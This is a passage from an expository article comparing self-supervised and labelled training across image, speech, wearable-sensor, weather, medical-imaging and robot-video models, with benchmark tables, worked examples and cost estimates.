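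The two methods are roughly equal on the first two tests, which concern a whole image. DINOv3 is far ahead on the tests that depend on parts of an image or on a particular building.

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, several times as many as either rival, but its size does not explain the pattern. Siméoni and colleagues also trained smaller networks to imitate DINOv3. At about 300 million parameters, the DINOv3 version scored 74.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 74.9% for Perception Encoder and 75.0% for SigLIP 2. On ADE20K, it scored 54.9%, compared with 39.7% for Perception Encoder and 43.6% for SigLIP 2. However, the small DINOv3 model had the benefit of a much larger teacher.

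Siméoni and colleagues also built complete systems on top of the frozen DINOv3 network. Their object detector reached a mean average precision of 66.1 on COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes. This score measures whether boxes are both in the right place and correctly named. The best competing system scored 66.0 after its developers had fine-tuned all 2 billion of its parameters. On ADE20K, the DINOv3 system scored 63.0%, the same as the best fine-tuned system. These results show that one network trained without labels can support several demanding systems without adjustment, but the systems built on it still used many labels. The COCO system has 100 million trained parameters on top of DINOv3, the ADE20K system has 927 million, and both were trained on large labelled sets beyond the one on which they were tested.

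The right kind of labels can also produce good local features. AM-RADIO, which learned by imitating several other models, including one trained on object outlines, scored 53.0% on ADE20K with a linear probe, only three points below DINOv3. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 do poorly on this test because of the limits of captions, not of supervision in general.

Fully supervised models still have a small lead on ImageNet. ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter Google network trained on a proprietary set of 3 to 4 billion labelled images, scored 89.5% with a linear probe, compared with 88.4% for DINOv3. On ObjectNet it scored 74.3%, nearly five points less than DINOv3. The test procedures differed slightly, so the ImageNet gap of about one point means little, but those differences are less likely to explain the ObjectNet gap.

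Siméoni and colleagues made a closer comparison using ConvNeXt, an efficient network design popular for small devices. They trained ConvNeXt networks to imitate DINOv3 and compared them with the standard versions, which had learned from the labels of ImageNet-22k, a set of 14 million images. The largest supervised network scored slightly higher than its DINOv3 counterpart on ImageNet with corrected labels at a resolution of 256 pixels (89.6% against 88.9%). It scored much lower on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes (58.4% against 81.3%) and on ADE20K (33.3% against 47.8%). The networks were identical in size and design, but DINOv3 had learned from more than a hundred times as many images. The comparison therefore shows the practical value of unlabelled data, but it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the number of images.

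Labelling billions of images would cost so much that nobody is likely to run a perfectly matched test against full supervision at this scale. The realistic choice is between training on images with captions and training on images alone.

### Do the tests smuggle language back in?

Web-DINO's success may still depend on human language. Unlike CLIP, it cannot name what is in a picture by itself. In the question-answering tests, the words come from Llama 3, which was trained on an enormous amount of human text and many examples of answered questions. The language model may play the same role for Web-DINO that captions played for CLIP.

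The objection is weaker than it looks, because Fan and colleagues claim only that the vision network needs no captions during pretraining. Both kinds of network were given the same language model and the same examples, so the language model cannot by itself explain why one did better. If the set-up favours either, it should be CLIP, which has already learned to arrange images by what people write about them.

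A different language model can nevertheless change the ranking. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, connected 70 vision networks to each of three small language models and averaged the results on 11 benchmarks. Here are three of the networks:

| Vision network | With Qwen2.5 | With Qwen3 | With SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
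| SigLIP 2, 86 million parameters | 47.8 | 46.6 | 38.9 |
| Web-DINO, 1 billion | 44.3 | 43.7 | 40.0 |
| DINOv3, 300 million | 36.9 | 39.5 | 36.6 |

SigLIP 2 beat a Web-DINO more than ten times its size with two of the language models and lost to it with the third. Fan and colleagues used only Llama 3, so their crossover at 5 billion parameters might come earlier or later with another model. DINOv3, the best of the three at outlining objects, came last with every language model. Yang and colleagues also found that linear-probe accuracy correlates only moderately with question-answering scores, at about 0.5 to 0.6, so an engineer who picks a vision network for a chatbot by its ImageNet score could easily pick the wrong one.

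Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested the vision networks without a language model. They trained a simple classifier on a network's representations of photographs, for example of horses, and tested it on images of printed words such as "horse". They also did the reverse. If a network links the word to the animal, a classifier trained on one should work on the other. Among models with about 1 billion parameters, a CLIP model had this link in its deepest layers. Web-DINO and the masked autoencoder could recognise both photographs and printed words, but the classifiers barely transferred between them. The objection is therefore partly right at this size, because Web-DINO can recognise the shape of a word but the language model has to supply its meaning.

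The 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO, which had also trained on more data, did show a measurable link between words and pictures. It can only have learned this from the images, presumably from examples such as labelled diagrams and signs next to what they describe. The name "language-free" is slightly misleading because, although these models never train on captions, half of their images contain writing. Captions also influenced which images they saw, because MetaCLIP's builders selected pictures by matching the captions to a long list of words and limiting how many pictures each common word could contribute.

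The last two rows of the DINOv3 table come closest to a test without either labels or a language model. To find other photographs of a landmark, a program ranks images by how similar their representations are to the query's. To locate an object, it groups the patches of one image by similarity. Neither task involves training a classifier, and human annotations are used mainly to score the answers, so DINOv3's large lead cannot come from labels added after pretraining. Training without captions does not guarantee this lead, since Web-DINO, which has a similar number of parameters, scored only 26.1% at locating objects. These tests are also biased toward DINO, because its objective rewards a network for matching different crops of the same scene, which helps it find a landmark again. Matching images with captions similarly helps a network answer questions in words.

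## Testing them on speech and instrument readings

Speech on the web often comes with subtitles or transcripts, so speech researchers, like image researchers, can choose between training on these readily available labels and training without labels. Instrument readings, such as heart-rate traces, rarely come with such text, so for most instruments the alternative to unlabelled data is a small labelled set.

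### What ten minutes of transcripts can do

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "Bruno finally meets the sea" and the program transcribes it as "Bruno finally meets sea", the error rate is 20%.

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) pretrained a network on 53,200 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. The network's first layers turn the sound wave into one list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. The training program hides about half of these lists, in stretches of roughly 0.3 seconds, and the network must pick the right sound for each hidden moment from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong candidates come from other moments in the same recording, so recognising the speaker's voice doesn't help. This is a contrastive objective, but it needs no altered copies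 of the data.

They then fine-tuned the network on different amounts of transcribed speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. These are the error rates on LibriSpeech's harder test set:

| Transcribed speech | Pretrained on 960 hours | Pretrained on 53,200 hours | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.8% | 8.2% | |
| 1 hour | 7.6% | 5.8% | |
| 10 hours | 6.1% | 4.9% | |
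| 100 hours | 5.0% | 4.0% | |
| 960 hours | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.6% |

With 100 hours of transcribed speech, the pretrained network made fewer errors than the same network trained from random weights on 960 hours. Pretraining on only the audio from those 960 transcribed hours lowered the error rate from 4.6% to 4.1%. Pretraining on 55 times as much unlabelled audio removed another 20% to 24% of the errors at every amount of labelled data, so the benefit had not begun to shrink at 960 labelled hours.

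The ten-minute result is less impressive than it sounds because a separate language model, trained on text, helped choose the most likely words, and all the audio came from people reading books aloud. Pseudo-labelling, in which a system trains on its own transcripts of the unlabelled audio, was also a strong alternative to pretraining. With all 960 labelled hours, the best such system reached 3.4%, practically the same as wav2vec 2.0. Pretraining was clearly ahead only when there were fewer labels.

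### Whisper's answer

Two years later OpenAI trained a speech recogniser called Whisper without any label-free training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, collected 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts. Many of the transcripts came from other recognition programs, and the researchers removed those they could detect, for example by discarding text that was all in capitals or never used a comma.

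On LibriSpeech's easier test, Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on LibriSpeech both had an error rate of 2.7%. On 13 other test sets, which include phone calls, meetings and talks, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. Whisper had not trained on any of these collections.

This result was strong evidence against the idea that unlabelled audio was enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The wav2vec 2.0 network had been trained on transcripts of audiobooks only, and Whisper had about five times as many parameters. Much of the gap probably comes from the variety of Whisper's transcripts. Other models could beat Whisper when they had suitable labels. On VoxPopuli, a multilingual set of political speeches, Whisper's error rate was 13.6%, against 10.6% for XLS-R, a multilingual descendant of wav2vec 2.0. Radford and colleagues suspected that the other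 models benefited from unlabelled audio from the same source and more transcripts for fine-tuning.

Whisper's scaling results show that adding labeled data helps, but with diminishing returns. Its average error rate in English fell from 30.5% with 3,405 hours of training data to 10.9% with 54,486 hours, but the full 681,070 hours reduced it only to 9.9%. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed audio. On that trend, a language with an error rate of 40% and 10 hours of transcribed audio would need 160 hours to reach 20% and 2,560 hours to reach 10%. Few of the world's 7,000 languages have close to that much transcribed audio.

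### Sixteen hundred languages

Meta returned to label-free pretraining for these languages. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks of up to 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of audio with the wav2vec 2.0 objective, then fine-tuned them on transcribed speech in more than 1,600 languages. They report a total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, but the parts they list add up to 177,700.

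The next table gives error rates per character instead of per word, averaged over the languages that Whisper supports:

| Test set | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual, smallest | Omnilingual, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS-Lab | 66 | 30.9% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Common Voice | 76 | 55.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 8 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

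Whisper kept its lead on the last test, which covers eight languages with plenty of transcripts. A group of languages that it handles very badly worsens its averages on the other tests. Omnilingual's advantage looks more moderate when languages are counted instead. Its largest model did better on 65 of the 81 languages in FLEURS, and on 24 of the 34 that are among the world's most spoken. The comparison also favours Omnilingual because its labelled data included training recordings from FLEURS, Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech, and its largest model received the name of the language along with the audio.

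A better test of the unlabelled audio is to set Omnilingual beside two older systems with the same recipe of label-free pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Keren and colleagues give these results for 102 languages in FLEURS:

| System | Unlabelled hours | Labelled hours | Parameters in the pretrained network | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS (Meta) | 500,000 | 45,000 | 1 billion | 6.3% |
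| USM (Google) | 12 million | 90,000 | 2 billion | 6.9% |
| Omnilingual | 4.3 million | 120,710 or more | 7 billion | 6.1% |

Omnilingual, the system with the most unlabelled audio, came last. It used nearly nine times as much audio as MMS and a network seven times as large, but gained only 0.2 points. The comparison isn't exact, because MMS had extra layers trained separately for each language, but past half a million hours the amount of audio evidently matters much less than it did for wav2vec 2.0.

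Accuracy in rare languages still depended heavily on labels. The largest model kept the character error rate below 10% in 95% of the languages with more than 10 labelled hours, but in only 36% of those with less. Keren and colleagues also removed 32 languages from the labelled training data. An ordinary fine-tuned model then got 26.3% of characters wrong in those languages, while a version that received ten transcribed examples along with each recording got 14.4% wrong. That is impressive for languages the model had never trained on with transcripts, but it is still too many errors for most uses.

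### Better audio, and labels made by machines

Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL*, provide a cleaner test of adding unlabelled speech. They started with 2.1 million hours of Finnish radio and television. Removing music and silence left 1.2 million hours, and removing repeats, such as jingles and advertisements, left 890,000. They then ran an existing speech recogniser on what remained and kept the 471,000 hours in which it gave its chosen characters an average probability of about 90% or more.

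Researchers pretrained the same network design as an earlier Finnish project, which had used 158,000 hours of mostly clean talk radio, and fine-tuned it on 4,600 transcribed hours. Error rates barely changed on parliamentary and colloquial speech, the kinds in the labelled set. The largest network's error rate fell from 22.4% to 19.5% on real broadcasts and from 5.4% to 3.9% on Common Voice. The broadcast test consists of only two one-hour programmes, but smaller networks improved on it too. More unlabelled audio therefore helped mainly with kinds of speech that the transcripts did not cover.

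For small networks, the architecture mattered more than the additional audio. At about 95 million parameters, the additional broadcasts reduced the error rate on Common Voice from 10.6% to 9.7%. Replacing the standard Transformer with a Conformer, which adds layers that detect local patterns, reduced it to 6.5%. The recogniser that selected the audio had learned from transcripts, so the filtering also depended on people.

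The largest commercial systems now mix the two approaches so much that they are hard to classify as either. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage called BEST-RQ, in which the network predicts code numbers for hidden stretches of unlabelled speech. In *BiRQ* (2025), a network trained only on labels had an error rate of 24.4% on LibriSpeech's harder test, and this objective lowered it to 20.5%. Alibaba's second stage is supervised, but Whisper and other recognisers produce the transcripts. Together, the two stages use tens of millions of hours of audio. A later stage trains the system, now joined to a language model, on another 20 million hours, mostly of speech with text.

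OpenAI similarly used the second version of Whisper to transcribe audio for training the third, according to *WorldSpeech* (2026). Once a language has a good recogniser, labelling speech costs little more than the computing needed to run the recogniser. The shortage of labels that motivated wav2vec 2.0 has therefore nearly disappeared for English, but it remains for languages that no machine can yet transcribe.

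### Wristbands and watches

People can transcribe speech years after it was recorded, but motion data from a wristband is almost impossible to label afterwards. Tang (2023) explains in *Self-supervised learning for data-efficient human activity recognition* that nobody can tell from a raw motion signal whether the wearer was climbing stairs or vacuuming. Researchers have to note the activity as it happens, usually by asking volunteers to follow a script in a laboratory. Many labelled datasets therefore cover fewer than 30 people for a few hours.

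Unlabelled recordings are far more plentiful than labelled ones. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) describes Google's Large Sensor Model, which was trained on up to 40 million hours of data from more than 165,000 people. The data are minute-by-minute summaries of heart rate, movement, skin temperature and three other kinds of reading. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes Apple's behaviour model, which used over 15 billion hourly measurements from 162,000 people. Its developers chose hourly summaries because many health conditions show up in habits over days and weeks, which a few seconds of raw signal can't reveal.

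The forty million hours of readings are a very small amount of data, even though they outnumber the hours of speech in Omnilingual. If each of the six kinds of reading were stored as one four-byte number per minute, the whole collection would fill about 58 gigabytes, as much as eight hours of video at LeCun's two megabytes per second. The collection offers variety among people, because each person contributes only about ten days on average.

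Even so, larger collections help. Google's researchers found scaling laws for filling in missing readings and predicting later ones, and the pretrained model needed fewer labelled examples to recognise exercise and other activities. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that accuracy improved most consistently when the model and dataset grew together, and that the improvement had not levelled off. Data will probably be harder to increase than model size, because privacy rules and incompatible devices make it difficult to pool health recordings.

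*Inertia-1* (2026) makes the broadest comparison with supervised training. It trained more than 1,000 models on motion data from over 115,000 people and tested them on everyday activities, sudden freezing in patients' walking, and disease prediction. Label-free pretraining consistently beat supervised training, but no single pretraining objective was best for every kind of task. More varied data gave steadier gains than larger models. Keeping the motion along all three axes, a choice engineers make before training, also worked better than reducing it to one overall strength.

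*OpenMHC* (2026), which introduces a large open collection of data from consumer devices, reports a more qualified result than *Inertia-1*. Pretraining improved results in some of its experiments, depending on how finely the data were sampled and whose data the model was pretrained on. The two findings are compatible, since *Inertia-1* covers motion sensors and *OpenMHC* covers health data from phones and watches more generally. A hospital that wants to use a pretrained model on patients much older than the people in the pretraining data should still run its own label curve.

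### Weather, where physics supplies the answers

Weather forecasting needs no annotators, because forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows. In *Self-supervised learning*, a lecture at the European weather centre ECMWF, Lessig (2025) treats forecasting as a case of filling in hidden data. His example is AtmoRep, a model trained on atmospheric data with some blocks hidden. Without further training, it can make a forecast by filling in a future block, or fill a gap between two known times.

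The history of the atmosphere used in forecasting combines measurements with model estimates. Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure different things at scattered places and times, and large parts of the ocean have no surface instruments. Forecasters therefore use reanalysis, in which a physics-based weather model reconstructs the past, continually adjusting the reconstruction to fit the measurements. This gives estimates of temperature, wind and pressure at every point of a regular grid, including places where nobody measured anything.

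A network that predicts the next state of a reanalysis is self-supervised in form, but its target is closer to a label, because a trusted procedure has already turned messy readings into the quantities forecasters care about. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS all learned mainly from these reconstructions of past weather. Lessig notes that they make useful forecasts for years later than those they trained on. Their success is good evidence that networks can learn from the past without annotators, but not that they can learn from raw sensor data.

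ECMWF's GraphDOP project predicts future instrument readings directly from earlier ones. This avoids copying the errors of the physics model behind a reanalysis, and it can use measurements that the reanalysis leaves out. But the network has to learn how the radiation a satellite measures relates to the temperature of the air below, and it has no training target where there are no instruments.

The choice of test can decide which method looks better. A network trained on reanalysis has an advantage when forecasts are scored against reanalysis, because it has learned to reproduce the same errors. Scoring both methods against readings from independent weather stations is fairer, although stations are sparse and mostly on land.

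### General and specialist models for medical images

Hospitals have large archives of scans, and they often have to choose between pretraining on these scans and using a model already pretrained on ordinary photographs. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options by fine-tuning about a dozen ultrasound models and several versions of DINOv3 on 21 ultrasound tasks, most of which had no more than 1,000 labelled training examples.

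DINOv3 did best at outlining diseased tissue such as tumours, with an overlap score of 0.794 out of 1. At outlining healthy organs it scored 0.822, while the leader, an ultrasound model called SAMUS, scored 0.826. That difference is smaller than the margin of error. SAMUS had learned from outlines drawn on tens of thousands of images, so here a modest labelled set was worth about as much as DINOv3's 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures. (One of the test collections was also in SAMUS's training data.)

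Specialist pretraining still led at diagnosis. On tasks such as deciding whether a growth is malignant, an ultrasound model called URFM scored 0.645 and the best DINOv3 model 0.583, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. URFM had learned to reproduce the representations of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. Radhachandran and colleagues think this training explains URFM's lead better than its million ultrasound images do. Two specialist models with some of the largest ultrasound collections did poorly, and others trained only on 280,000 thyroid scans matched or beat them in every category.

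With microscope slides, too, the amount of training data is only weakly linked to the quality of the model. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about 575,000 tissue slides, after balancing common and rare patterns. It averaged 0.780 on a standard set of ten tasks, compared with 0.786 for Virchow2, which used 3.1 million slides.

They also measured whether the models group images by biology or by hospital. For each small image, they checked whether its nearest neighbours showed the same kind of tissue but came from a different hospital. On slides from breast cancer patients, HERO scored 0.836 out of 1. A model called Phikon-v2 scored 0.019, so it grouped the images almost entirely by where they came from, as in the earlier example of the two scanners.

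### What the saved labels are worth

The results for wav2vec 2.0 make it possible to compare the price of labels with the price of pretraining. With 100 transcribed hours, the pretrained network had error rates of 2.0% and 4.0% on the two LibriSpeech tests. Without pretraining, it needed 960 hours for 2.1% and 4.6%. Pretraining therefore saved at least 860 hours of transcription. It kept 128 graphics processors busy for 5.2 days, which is

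128 × 5.2 × 24 ≈ 16,000 processor-hours,

or about 18.6 for each hour of transcription saved. Pretraining pays for itself if transcribing an hour of speech costs more than 18.6 times as much as renting a processor for an hour.

Suppose a processor costs $2 an hour and a transcriber charges $1 per minute of audio. Pretraining then costs $32,000 and saves $51,600 in transcription. If transcription cost less than $37 per hour of audio, buying the labels would be cheaper. The saving hardly depends on which supervised network is used for comparison, since the best one that Baevski and colleagues list, a Conformer trained on all 960 transcribed hours, was only 0.1 points better on each test than the pretrained network with 100 transcribed hours. But this estimate leaves out the cost of failed runs, storage and fine-tuning, and it assumes that nobody has already transcribed the speech. Web transcripts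 and machine recognisers have since made that assumption unrealistic for English.

The calculation is very different when labels need a specialist. Li and colleagues trained HERO on 32 processors for about ten days, or 7,680 processor-hours, which would cost $15,360 at the same assumed price. If a pathologist costs $100 an hour and labels 30 slides an hour, the same money would buy about 4,600 labels, enough for less than 1% of HERO's slides. Li and colleagues tested the model on 39 whole-slide clinical tasks, so pretraining would pay for itself if it saved an average of only about 120 labels per task.

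## Learning about the physical world from video

Training data for robots is even harder to get than a pathologist's labels, because somebody has to move the machine while its sensors record both the movement and the result. Ordinary video has no such record of actions, but there is vastly more of it. If a network could learn from video how objects behave, it might need robot recordings only to learn what the robot's arm does.

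### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two stages. In the first, a network learned to predict the representations of hidden parts of video clips. The training data consisted of about 1.73 million hours of video, nearly all from YouTube, and a million ImageNet photographs.

This stage taught the network a lot about motion. With frozen weights and a small classifier on top, the best version identified 77.3% of actions in clips of people handling objects. DINOv2 and Perception Encoder, which work on single images, reached 50.7% and 55.4%, but the models had different training data. In a fairer comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, LeVJEPA, which learns from clips, was nearly twice as accurate on motion as a DINOv2 model trained with the same amount of computing on single frames of the same videos.

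V-JEPA 2 could also predict people's actions. Given kitchen footage that stopped one second before an action, it included the right action in its top five predictions 39.7% of the time. The previous best system scored 27.6%, despite having 8 billion parameters to V-JEPA 2's 1 billion. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the network and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. That is about one hour of robot data for every 28,000 hours of video. Each frame comes with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next counts as the action. The predictor learns to forecast the representation of the next frame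 from the current frame and the action.

Assran and colleagues call these recordings unlabelled because training ignored which task the operator was attempting and whether the attempt succeeded. The term is reasonable, since nobody had to annotate the recordings. But web video lacks those seven numbers, and somebody had to operate the arm to produce them.

An engineer sets the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program generates 800 small random movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the photograph. It keeps the best movements and generates new ones close to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

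They tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which imitates human demonstrations, and Cosmos, a video generator that they adapted to predict the results of actions. They tested Cosmos in only one of the laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
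| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% | |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% | |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 0% |

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2's predictor used only 23,000 recordings. This suggests that video can replace a lot of action data. However, neither rival is a version of V-JEPA 2 trained without the million hours of video, so the table cannot separate the effect of the video from the effect of planning. The samples are also small. In ten trials, a robot with a true success rate of 60% has about a 90% chance of succeeding between four and eight times.

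The robot also needed human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, it received two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. The position mattered because the network cannot reliably determine which direction is "forward" when the base of the arm is out of view.

Alrasheed and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. In a simulated environment, they attached an identical predictor and planner to each of their frozen video networks and used the same action data for all of them. Both V-JEPA models completed nearly every task, while VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism failed most of the time. The networks still differed in their training videos.

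*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) changed the first stage so that the loss also covers the visible patches and several intermediate layers. Accuracy on the object-handling clips rose only from 77.3% to 77.7%, but the robot's success rate at grasping rose by 20 percentage points. The new model also estimated distances about as well as DINOv3, with an error of 0.307 against 0.309. Grasping probably benefits more from locating objects precisely than from naming the action, so a recognition test can miss improvements that are useful for robotics.

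### Testing for surprise

Psychologists study what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears, babies who expect objects to keep existing tend to look longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the same idea to networks. The network is given the start of a clip and predicts the representation of what follows. They measure its surprise as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the frames that come next.

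The test uses pairs of clips that differ only in the impossible event. The network gets a pair right if

surprise at the impossible clip − surprise at the possible clip > 0.

Suppose Bruno runs behind a beach hut. The average error might be 0.40 if he comes out on the other side and 0.43 if he vanishes. The answer counts as correct because the error is 0.03 higher when he vanishes. Guessing would be right half the time.

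V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was right on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests. It did well when objects vanished or changed shape, but in one of these tests it did no better than an untrained network when objects changed colour, passed through each other or collided unrealistically.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four clips, arranged so that the same event is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. For example, a ball can roll straight along a clear path, but not through a brick. This prevents a model from succeeding by learning that certain movements look odd.

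| | First IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The models' main-set scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and reported the best. Even so, every model scores much closer to chance than to human performance. V-JEPA 2 trained on eleven times as many videos as V-JEPA, yet it scored lower on the first test and only four points higher on the second. Poor memory may be part of the reason. Garrido and colleagues note that these networks usually process only three or four seconds of video at a time, which is a problem when an object stays hidden for longer.

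The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and measuring surprise may not reveal everything a network has learned. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise impossible clips from the networks' internal representations. The classifiers scored 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2, with similar results for video generators and V-JEPA-style networks. The networks therefore hold some information about physics that their predictions do not show, but far too little to match people.

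### Video from a child's head

Assran and colleagues' pool contains about 108 times as many hours of video as the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has spent awake. Yet babies pass simple tests that measure surprise before their first birthday, so the kind of video may matter more than the amount.

Researchers can test this with video from head cameras worn by children. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University showed that a network could learn some words from 61 hours of one child's video and transcripts of the speech around the child. Given a word, it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time. However, the transcripts provided weak supervision, and a network can recognise a ball without knowing how balls move.

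In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. On IntPhys 2, a direct test of physical understanding, the model scored 50%, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2. The researchers describe the scores as similar and put SAYCam at 0.01% of V-JEPA 2's training data, although 472 of 1.73 million hours is closer to 0.03%.

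Both models failed the test, on which guessing scores 50%, so their results don't show that a few hundred hours of a child's video are as good as a million hours from the web. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of web tutorials scored 54%, and a masked autoencoder trained on SAYCam scored 53%.

The models also differed greatly in how long they trained. Garrido and colleagues trained their 128-hour model on the equivalent of 30 years of video by repeating each clip about 2,000 times, and it got more than 70% of pairs right on every property they considered in the first IntPhys. According to *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026), the SAYCam model processed only about 260 hours of video in total. That is about half of one pass through its data. Longer training might have helped it on easier tests, but probably not much on IntPhys 2, where the 128-hour model also did badly.

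Xu and Cai trained another V-JEPA model on BabyView, a newer head-camera collection of about 868 hours. They compared it with the SAYCam model and with the much larger V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Besides averaging surprise over a whole clip, they marked where and when the impossible event becomes visible and measured surprise there.

The two measures often disagreed. Early in the BabyView model's training, they gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs from a test called Physical Concepts. The model was right on 66 pairs by the overall measure and 71 by the local one, both below the 75 expected from guessing. On pairs that test whether objects move along continuous paths, the SAYCam model scored about 80% overall but only 54% locally, so much of its apparent success came from the wrong part of the picture. The larger V-JEPA scored about 68% overall and 73% locally.

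By the end of training, the BabyView model was still near 50% on Physical Concepts and had reached only the mid-50s on the first IntPhys. It trailed V-JEPA by much more than it had gained from training. But V-JEPA had about seven times as many parameters and trained on 100 times as many clips, so the result does not show that web video is better than video from a child's point of view.

### Volume, variety and inborn structure

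Training on more video has brought modest gains. When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average accuracy on six recognition tests rose by one percentage point. A larger network added 1.5 points. In a separate test, selecting YouTube clips that resembled existing research collections added 1.4 points over using unselected clips, a larger gain than the one from the elevenfold increase in videos.

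A pool of 1.73 million hours also overstates how much video a network trains on. Xu and Cai count about 405 million training samples for one version of V-JEPA 2. A quarter were photographs, so if each clip lasts four seconds, the network trained on roughly 340,000 hours of video, about the total time 21 four-year-olds have been awake. It would have used only about 5% of the largest YouTube collection.

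The variety of the video matters too. Garrido and colleagues found that a network trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance on the first IntPhys, while one trained on 1,289 hours of tutorials scored high. Head-camera footage comes from only a few homes. SAYCam's 472 hours, recorded from three children at about two hours a week, equal 3% of one four-year-old's waking life.

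The results also bear on an old debate about whether babies are born with knowledge of objects. Supporters of "core knowledge" think they are, and point out that even chicks show similar expectations. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA's success makes such knowledge unnecessary, since nobody built objects into the network. The experiment shows that a network can learn from video to pass the first IntPhys, but not that babies learn the same way. The poor scores on IntPhys 2 also leave open the possibility that some built-in structure would help. Children can also decide to push a cup and watch what happens, an advantage that head-camera video doesn't capture.

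### Why watching is not always enough

Suppose a network watches dashboard video from a city where it rains 20% of the time and drivers use their wipers only in the rain. Traffic is slow 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it is dry. The network learns, correctly, that traffic is slow 90% of the time when wipers are moving. It could easily treat the wipers as the cause of the slow traffic, especially if the rain is hard to see.

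Now suppose somebody switches the wipers on at random times. Traffic will be slow with a probability of

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%,

exactly as it is when the wipers stay off at random times. The first figure is good enough for a spectator who wants to predict the next scene. Anyone who wants to change the scene needs the second, and no amount of similar video will reveal it without some assumption about what causes what.

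Recorded actions help a model learn the effects of actions because they show what happened after someone intervened. They don't guarantee that it will, since a skilled operator chooses actions to suit the situation, as a driver turns on the wipers when it rains. If the operator closes the gripper only around a cup, the recordings never show what happens when it closes on air. Droid's failed attempts are useful for this reason, and Assran and colleagues kept them.

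How a model uses the actions also matters. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gave three models the actions of a robot arm that none of them had seen in training and compared their forecasts with what followed, using R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. All three models had encoders of the same capacity, but after six steps the paper's own model, A-JEPA, scored 0.94, while the other two scored 0.49 and −3.96.

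A model trained on video can fail to account for a cause that is in plain view. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 video generators pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, one picture shows a box resting safely near the edge of a table, and the other shows it a few millimetres further out, about to fall. A model solves a pair only if it generates the right outcome for both pictures.

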